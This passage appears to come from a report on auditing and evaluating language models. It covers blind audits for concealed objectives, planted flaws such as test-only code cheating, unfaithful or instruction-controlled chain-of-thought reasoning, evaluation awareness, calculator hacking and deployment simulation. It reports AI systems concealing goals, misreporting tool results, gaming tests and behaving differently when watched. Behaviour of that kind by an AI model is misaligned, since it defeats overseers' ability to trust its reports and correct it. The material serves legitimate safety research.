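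At this point the agent had only a lead, since a model can have a feature for regulation without opposing regulation. The agent then asked the model about various policies, and the answers revealed a bias against regulating AI in particular. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. Ordinary chat could have revealed the bias, but without the lead the agent rarely asked the right questions. Other tools provided better leads. The agent succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two methods that don't use internals.

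The researchers could check the agent's conclusion because they had planted the behaviour. For a behaviour that nobody planted, an examiner can change the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes. Karvonen and colleagues did this when the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 cases, Gemma's answers gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. After Karvonen's team renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 answers contained the mistake, so the names had caused it. For a claim about an internal feature, the equivalent check is to strengthen or suppress the feature by steering.

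### Blind audits

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective without knowing what to look for. They trained a language model to seek high scores from its reward model, the network that scores answers during reinforcement learning, and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that investigated found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting the active features of a sparse autoencoder was one of several techniques that led teams to it. The 2025 study also introduced a method that doesn't use internals, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can reveal things the model learned to hide only in its replies.

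The audit shows that people can find a concealed objective, at least when they know there may be one. But four teams are too few to tell whether success depends on access, skill or luck, and auditors who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise. AI agents can start each audit with no memory of the last, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested them as auditors of models with inserted flaws.

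AuditBench extends this to 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and invented citations. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents about it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, had 16 attempts at each model with each tool. An attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

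| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to answers, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper model generates many different prompts and runs them all. Without it, the same three methods did no better than ordinary chat, often because the agent hardly used them.

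How much the internal tools helped depended on how the models were trained. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker method against admissions. They made a difference of about one point when example conversations replaced the documents. They lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 points on the two groups trained with the stronger method. Their average effect across all four groups was close to zero. Steering towards honesty performed particularly badly, and the other four tools averaged about three points better than ordinary chat.

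The agent didn't always make use of the evidence from internal tools. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only passed the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A better agent might get more out of the same tool. Internal tools didn't help at all with another model, which gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent found this behaviour by having the model write users' messages, in which the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic.

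The three best methods all require control over the raw text that goes into the model, which members of the public don't usually have, so these results don't show that a chat window is enough.

### When a model explains itself wrongly

Tools that examine a model's internals should be most useful when the model's own explanations are missing or false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small language models that each used a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each rule used one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models had been trained to explain their rule correctly, a third to give a false explanation, and the rest had not been trained to explain it. An auditing agent saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then had to predict 90 more decisions.

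| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching is one of several tools that use gradients, which are also used in training, to estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the decision. It was the only tool in the table that helped whether or not the explanations were true. Zhong and colleagues found that its scores mostly reflected whether a fact mattered to the decision. The sparse autoencoder could show which facts were in the input, but its scores contained almost no information about whether those facts mattered to the decision.

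On the models with false explanations, a simple program with no access to internals was 78.5% accurate, against 78.7% for relevance patching. It searched for rules that fitted the ten decisions and took a majority vote. The program had an advantage because it was given the form of the rule, which real auditors seldom know. Still, more careful reasoning about the outputs may provide part of the apparent benefit of looking inside.

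### Planted flaws and natural ones

Most of these experiments use planted flaws, which may be unusually easy to find, partly because the training that plants them can leave traces of its own. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that auditors could uncover planted false facts by asking a model whether it had any "surprising beliefs", which worked because of quirks in the training documents. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined a later set of models with planted biases and found that auditing without internals succeeded more often on the models that stated their bias more readily (a correlation of 0.79).

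Szablewski and colleagues tested how the training method affects how easily internal tools can find a model's quirks. They used seven methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how easily the tools found it still varied greatly with the method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder to find in models that had picked them up by training on another model's answers.

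Karvonen and colleagues collected odd responses to real users' prompts, showing behaviour that nobody had planted. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would remove the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders did not improve the predictions, even after another AI system had spent a night trying to find better ways to use them. All three had helped in earlier audits of planted flaws.

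Their explanation is that a planted flaw tends to show up in the activations as something foreign. If a model is hiding a secret word, for example, a tool may find that word active when it appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural failure is often something ordinary in the prompt, like the names `max` and `min`. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement of the connection for only 0.6% of the real causes.

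The experiment is biased because it covers only failures that a changed prompt can explain, and nobody needs internal tools for those. It also excludes steering, because changing the model's activations comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to forecast.

Planted flaws are still useful because testers know what a tool should find. If a tool misses a flaw under favourable conditions, there is little reason to trust it under worse ones. Natural flaws may be easier to find in one respect, because a network that picked up a shortcut by accident hasn't been trained to deny it, as AuditBench's models were trained to do with their flaws.

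### False readings

Sheshadri and colleagues found that steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have. The agent then spent its time investigating these false reports, which helps explain the 22.3% success rate.

Natural-language autoencoders have a different weakness, because their descriptions are judged by whether the second network can rebuild the activations from them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that this doesn't penalise false additions. If "the user is an angry lawyer" and "the user is an angry doctor" lead to the same rebuilt activations, training doesn't favour the true one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by changing the method, but found that long training could make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

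The usual defence of these tools is that examiners should treat their output as a source of ideas and test each idea separately, as in the audit of the model that opposed AI regulation. A false reading then wastes time but does not lead to a wrong conclusion. But Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The defence also fails when there is no separate way to check an idea. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic uses tools that examine a model's internals for such questions in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. One example is whether Claude Mythos 5 recognises that it is being tested without mentioning it. The cards mostly present these findings with caution.

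### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. Anyone can read it without special tools, and sometimes it contains a plain statement that the model is about to cheat. But the reasoning is itself an output of the network, so it may leave out what determined the answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that the model's reasoning had become less dependable evidence of its behavior. OpenAI had a second model read the reasoning and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced it. Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it was shorter and sometimes almost empty. Much of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning, but it remained in some tests. For example, a patient's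 opinion in a health question shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

Astra can also change its written reasoning when instructed to. OpenAI gave models problems with instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, the question asked for the name of a historical official, and the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer, so it can't have found the name through the written reasoning.

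These results show what Astra can do when instructed, not how often it writes misleading reasoning without being told to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires it to write down. But Astra can do many more tasks without writing anything, and the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that the length of the tasks it can do this way may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI doesn't know why control over the reasoning increased, though it is fairly confident that the network's design didn't cause this. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which runs the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work between written words. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes experts who worry mainly that other companies may follow OpenAI and take the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning.

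A reviewer can still learn a lot from reasoning that reveals misconduct, but reasoning that looks innocent is weak evidence that the system behaved well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that audits need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought, and the company is studying ways to monitor activations. Given the results above, monitoring activations is not yet a dependable replacement for reading the chain of thought.

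### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that the chance of a hidden flaw before an audit is *q*, that the auditors find such flaws with probability *s*, and that they never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the flaw is there falls to

*q*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *qs*).

If *q* is 10% and *s* is 58%, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, a clean audit reduces the chance to about 4.5%. If *s* is instead 22.2%, the average over all tools on the hardest group of models, a clean audit reduces it only to about 8%.

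Nobody knows *s* for a natural flaw in a new system. We can't get it from AuditBench, partly because the agents there always make ten guesses and aren't penalized for wrong ones. In a real audit, nine false reports of flaws would matter, and auditors who avoid making them would probably also miss more real flaws.

A developer could better estimate how well auditors find flaws by planting various flaws in some copies of the system and mixing these with unaltered copies, without telling the auditors which are which. This would measure how often those auditors miss flaws and raise false alarms on that system. They could still be worse at finding flaws that weren't planted, but the developer would have a detection rate to adjust downward.

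### What a proof can add

For some properties, a mathematical proof rules out missed failures. A *neural-network verifier* is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range.

Take a tiny network that decides refunds. Its input *x* is the amount a customer claims, divided by the price paid, and its output *y* is the share of the price that the shop refunds:

*y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1).

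The shop wants a proof that *y* never exceeds 1 for any *x* from 0 to 2. A quick method is to work out the range of each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between −1 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.

The verifier can then split the problem at *x* = 1. Below 1, the second term is zero, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. Above 1, *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1), which is exactly 1. The property therefore holds for infinitely many inputs, which testing them one by one could not have shown.

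Each "max" is a neuron that is either off or on, and every combination may need its own calculation. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, a number with 91 digits. Verifiers use rough ranges to rule out most of them. Researchers have proved properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size this way. Methods that rely more on rough ranges can handle much larger image classifiers, but their results are often inconclusive. Nobody has proved general good behaviour for a leading language model.

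Apart from size, another difficulty is that the property must be a precise statement about inputs and outputs. A typical property for an image classifier is that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. A proof of this covers only one photograph and its near copies, and it doesn't show that the original label was correct. Nobody has a formula for "polite" or "melanoma" that a verifier could use to check correctness.

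For the refund network, the proof closes the checking gap by showing that no input in the assumed range can break the written rule. The requirement gap remains because the rule limits only the size of a refund, and the network pays every claim, including those from people who are owed nothing. The environment gap also remains because the proof takes the price as given. The proof would still be correct if the shop's records listed a $30 lamp at $300 and a customer claimed and received $300 for it.

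## Tests the system can recognise, and rehearsal with real conversations

A test can copy many of the conditions of real use, but it is still a test, and a language model can often detect that from clues such as exam-style wording or invented data. If the model then behaves differently, the test measures behaviour that users won't get. This is a kind of environment gap.

*Evaluation awareness* is a system's judgement, correct or not, that it is being tested. The term doesn't imply consciousness. Researchers use it for three different findings: a model can tell a test from real use when asked, it mentions a test in its reasoning without being asked, or it behaves differently because it judges that it is being tested. Only a change in behaviour can distort a test result, and the first two findings don't prove that behaviour changed.

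Suppose a shop's refund assistant takes a share *r* of the test requests for tests. If its error rate is *f*<sub>1</sub> on those requests and *f*<sub>0</sub> on the others, the test shows an error rate of

*rf*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *r*)*f*<sub>0</sub>.

With *r* at 90%, *f*<sub>1</sub> at 1% and *f*<sub>0</sub> at 5%, the error rate in testing is 1.4%. If the assistant mistakes 5% of real customers for testers, its error rate in use is 4.8%, more than three times as high. But if *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>0</sub> are equal, the share of tests the assistant recognises makes no difference.

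### Whether a model can tell

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models recognise tests. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether somebody wanted a practical task done or wanted to measure the model's performance. A record's score is the share of the model's answers that indicate a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could do little better than chance for another.

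They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. The questions may also make a model more suspicious, but this doesn't affect the result if it raises all scores equally.

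Style also affected the scores. All the judges rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by other models, and which model wrote the conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The difference remained even after the judging model rewrote the last nine messages.

### Whether it writes so

Developers usually measure unprompted recognition by having a second model search the reasoning for statements about being tested. This misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested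 without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone who looked only at the written reasoning would have concluded that recognition was becoming less common.

Some more recent rates are much higher. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of six models on a safety test called "Respect Warnings". The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models therefore quite often mistake real work for a test. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

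Anthropic also looks inside the network for signs that the model has recognised a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, its tools linked this recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the records from an automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), LessWrong user cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether these choices made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43% figure also depends on how accurate the internal tools are. Donnelly and colleagues tried three kinds of internal tool on a model built so that they would know when it had recognised a test, and none detected this reliably.

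### Whether it acts differently

A model that recognises a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It might also do badly on purpose. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, considers this possibility for tests of dangerous abilities.

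The simplest experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice used a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of the runs. When the researcher added one sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls these results very tentative. They come from a single task, chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference, and a model that responds to being told about a test may respond differently to subtler clues.

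Other experiments changed models' recognition of tests directly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes one in which suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less and misbehave more. But Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing written statements about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found that open models' ability to detect tests was only weakly related to changes in their behaviour, although it examined those changes in depth in just one model.

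Most surprisingly, Hsu and Arnesen found that all six of their models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. A model's guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised that it was being tested. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where their reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, but in 22.8% of runs where they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. Perhaps they then treated the warning itself as planted.

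The real cases were only roughly comparable to the test cases, and the runs with right and wrong guesses may have differed in other ways. But the study shows that developers can't assume a model will look safer than it is when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, adds that models that scored better on this test still tended to do better in real use. So the test could help rank models even though its estimates of how often they fail were wrong.

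The effect varies so much between models and tests that knowing how many tests a model recognised isn't enough to correct its score. More realistic tests would help, but OpenAI warns that a setting that seems real to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next.

### Rehearsing a release

One way to make a test realistic is to build it from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI developed for this, called *deployment simulation*. It takes conversations that people had with an earlier model and lets the new one write the next reply:

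1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations between users and the earlier model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model, the candidate for release, answer that message in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking yet.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list, fix a grader for each kind, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast for real use.
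5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

A shop could do the same with its refund assistant. Suppose a customer wrote that her lamp had arrived cracked, the old assistant asked for a photograph, and she replied that her camera was broken. The shop would delete the old assistant's next reply and let the new one answer. The shop doesn't have to invent a customer or guess which requests will cause trouble.

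If the grader finds *K* failures of some kind in *N* replies, the forecast is

(*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1).

The added half keeps the forecast above zero when the sample contains no failures. With no failures in 200,000 replies, for example, the forecast is about one in 400,000.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, programming with Codex, and any conversation with an attached file, so the results cover much of ChatGPT's use, but not all of it.

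The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. The graders were copies of GPT-5 with written instructions, and each one judged only the last reply.

The strictest test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the real failure rates. For the three earlier models, they applied the method after the results were known.

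### What the forecasts got right

The table shows six of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies. The first column of figures gives the rate for GPT-5.2, the model that supplied the old conversations.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
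| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for misstated tool results was almost exact, although the rate had tripled. Across all models and kinds of failure, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Forecast and actual rates were also strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but some failures are hundreds of times as common as others, so even a rough guess for each would produce a high correlation.

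OpenAI already had a *hard-prompt test set* called Challenging Prompts, made of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Because such a set concentrates on difficult cases, its failure rate is much higher than the rate in ordinary use. The set can still be informative if the two rates rise and fall together. To compare the methods, Williams and colleagues tested whether each could predict if a failure would become more or less common with the next model.

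The main comparison covers the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did in 7. These cases come from three releases and include only the nine kinds of harmful content that the hard prompts test. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

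The difference between 12 and 7 comes from five cases. Three of them concern extremism, where no model failed on any of the hard prompts, so those prompts couldn't predict a direction and the researchers counted all three cases as misses. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind test on GPT-5.4. The simulation was right in all four and the hard prompts were right in two, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

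For six of these nine kinds of failure, the simulation also came closer to the actual rates than the hard prompts did. To turn hard-prompt results into forecasts, the researchers had fitted a line for each kind of failure to the results of three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so a better conversion might have narrowed the difference. The researchers also corrected a mistake that had made the hard prompts look worse. Because they did so after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the corrected result (*p* = 0.047) as confirming their hypothesis.

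### What the forecasts got wrong

There is an even simpler method, which is to assume that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this, and the evidence didn't support them. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual results. For a forecast rate *p* and *K* failures in *N* real replies, the score is

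−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

where lower is better. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. The *p*-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two thirds of the time.

This measure gives more weight to common failures. The simulation's largest gain, on misstated tool results, almost exactly cancelled its largest loss, on statements the model had treated as false in its own reasoning. Most of the remaining difference came from calculator hacking. Without it, the two methods would have had nearly the same average score, which still wouldn't have justified the resources a simulation needs.

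The researchers point out that the simulation came closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about. It came closer for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and picking out the large changes afterwards favours the simulation, because the old rate is bound to be a poor forecast for them.

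*Calculator hacking* is a form of reward hacking in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 was a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A developer who relied on that forecast would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

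Yet calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the method can discover new failures. When the researchers later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, the automatic search found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. It was the only new kind of dishonest or otherwise misaligned behaviour the researchers knew of in those conversations, and it was fairly common.

For GPT-5.4, a search of the real conversations found no new kinds of failure. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the search finds every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. The search's one success was in finding a common failure, which is little evidence for that assumption.

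### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't run the model in the same way as the real service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. The model and messages were the same as in real use, so any difference from the real failure rate had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's answers to older messages from GPT-5.2's conversations, which showed the effect of the change in messages.

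The two errors multiply:

forecast / actual = (rate on old messages / rate on new messages) × (rate on new messages / actual).

The two errors can also partly or fully cancel. If the old messages make a failure look half as common as it is and the environment makes it look twice as common, the forecast is exactly right by accident.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. If they are right, the next forecasts should be noticeably better.

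Even with good software, real failure rates change over time. For a typical kind of failure, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI also updates the instructions that accompany each conversation, so not all of this variation comes from users. The researchers suggest using only the latest conversations, instead of sampling from a longer period as they did.

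### Whether the model recognises a rehearsal

Williams and colleagues also measured how often GPT-5.2 recognised the simulation. A separate copy of the model read each record and judged whether it came from a test. Other graders searched the model's reasoning for statements about its conduct being tested, and for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how somebody might oversee or score the model.

| Material | Judged a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a test of conduct | Metagaming |
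|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME mathematics questions | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The model recognised nearly all the ordinary tests when asked, but its reasoning often didn't mention being tested. Even the 26.80% rate of such mentions for scheming, or covert misbehaviour, comes almost entirely from one of 15 tests. In eight of the others, the reasoning never mentioned a test of conduct.

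The ordinary tests were also easy to spot. Many required output such as a file called `solution.py`, while the real conversations came only from ChatGPT, so the format alone was often enough to identify a test. It would be fairer to compare programming tests with real programming work.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* concludes that a model in a simulation doesn't realise it is being tested. The similar rates support this for GPT-5.2, but in that experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a real rehearsal, the candidate continues conversations that a different model began, and Li and colleagues found that the first model's style remains detectable. Newer models may also be better at recognising tests. According to Infobae, OpenAI now warns that even replayed conversations can look artificial if the simulated tools give inconsistent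 answers.

### Why tool use is hard to rehearse

Simulating a chat requires only the text of the conversation. An agent that writes software also reads files, runs programs and contacts other services, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. By the time of the rehearsal, the files have changed and the services may give different answers. Letting the candidate work on the live systems would be dangerous, because it could leak data or delete files, the kind of behaviour the developer is trying to predict.

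Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' replies. To make the replies realistic, they gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI staff.

A judging model then saw one real and one simulated ending for the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases without the additional material and in 49.5% with all of it, where 50% would mean the judge could only guess. The researchers had also adjusted the judge and the simulator in turn over eight rounds, so a different judge might find clues that theirs missed. They used only sessions for which they had the complete code.

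The original tool replies help most when the candidate does roughly what the old model did. If the candidate takes a very different approach, the simulator has to invent more of the replies, and this may happen just when the candidate behaves in a way its developers haven't seen before.

### What a rehearsal cannot reach

Old conversations show what people asked of the old model. If the new model can book flights and the old one couldn't, nobody will have asked the old one to, and the rehearsal won't include any failed bookings. Usage also changes with the seasons, the news and new tools. Williams and colleagues therefore describe their forecasts as estimates for the messages they sampled, and warn against relying on them after a big change in what a model can do.

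Failures that build up over many messages are also hard to rehearse. A customer might ask for an undeserved refund eight times, becoming angrier each time. If the old assistant refused the first seven requests, the new one has to answer the eighth with those refusals in the conversation, which may make it more likely to refuse too. In real use, the new assistant might have given in at the third request. The researchers found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts when they simulated several turns, but these experiments were preliminary, and graders that judge only the last reply are poorly suited to finding this kind of failure.

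The check after release uses the same graders as the forecast, so it can't reveal what they miss. If a grader misses nine lies in ten both times, the two rates will agree and the forecast will look accurate. Some graders also need the model's written reasoning to detect dishonesty, so they would become less reliable if future models wrote down less of their reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra already does.

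OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. Even after a million replies without a failure, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about one in 330,000. For such rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling, and they still consider red-teaming and hard-prompt test sets necessary.

### A version for outsiders

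Only the company that runs a chatbot has its users' private conversations. To see whether others could use the method, Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Three GPT-5 models each wrote new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

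The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would fail less often were right 63.9% of the time, only a little better than guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for dishonesty and similar failures from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

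WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, so it may work less well for other companies' chatbots, and it can't show how agents will behave in long programming tasks. An auditor who wants results before a release needs access to the unreleased model. Anyone can publish a forecast made this way, but the failure rates needed to check it come from private conversations, so outsiders have to rely on the company to report them.

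## Deciding on release, and failures found afterwards

The evidence for a release decision is usually mixed. The benchmark score may have risen while repeated runs disagree, and a few testers may dislike the system without being able to explain why. No formula can turn this evidence into a decision, so someone has to decide which results can stop the release. If they wait until the results are in, they will be tempted to excuse the bad ones.

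### From test results to a decision

Whether a system is good enough depends on what it will be used for. A shop might let an assistant draft replies that a clerk reads, but not let the same assistant pay refunds on its own. Once the developer knows the use, they can set a threshold for each thing that matters in it.

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes two kinds of threshold. The first is for failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise. If testing finds one, the developers have to fix it and retest until it is gone. The second is for everything else, where they can compare the system with its previous version, with people who do the same work, or with similar systems.

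Retesting a repaired system on the same cases has the same drawback as reusing a held-out test set, so the final test needs new cases. Comparing each release with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If each release is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten releases can lose ten points in total even though each one passes.

An *assurance case* puts the reasoning behind a release in writing. It consists of a claim that the system is acceptable for a stated use, the evidence, an argument for why the evidence supports the claim, and the known objections. An assurance case about safety is usually called a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did.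 *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers of the most advanced systems to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

### A refund assistant with a good average

Suppose a shop wants an assistant to decide refund requests of up to $100 on its own and pass larger ones to a clerk. Before testing, the manager writes down four claims that together would make this acceptable. The testers then take 600 real requests from the past month and run each one through the assistant five times.

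| Claim | Threshold | Result | Known objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions are usually right | 90% of runs | 92% | The answer key comes from clerks, who make mistakes |
| A customer's result doesn't depend on luck | Right in all five runs for 95% of requests | 80% | Clerks may be inconsistent too |
| The assistant rarely pays refunds that it shouldn't | At most 1 request in 200 | None in 3,000 runs | Few of the 600 customers were dishonest |
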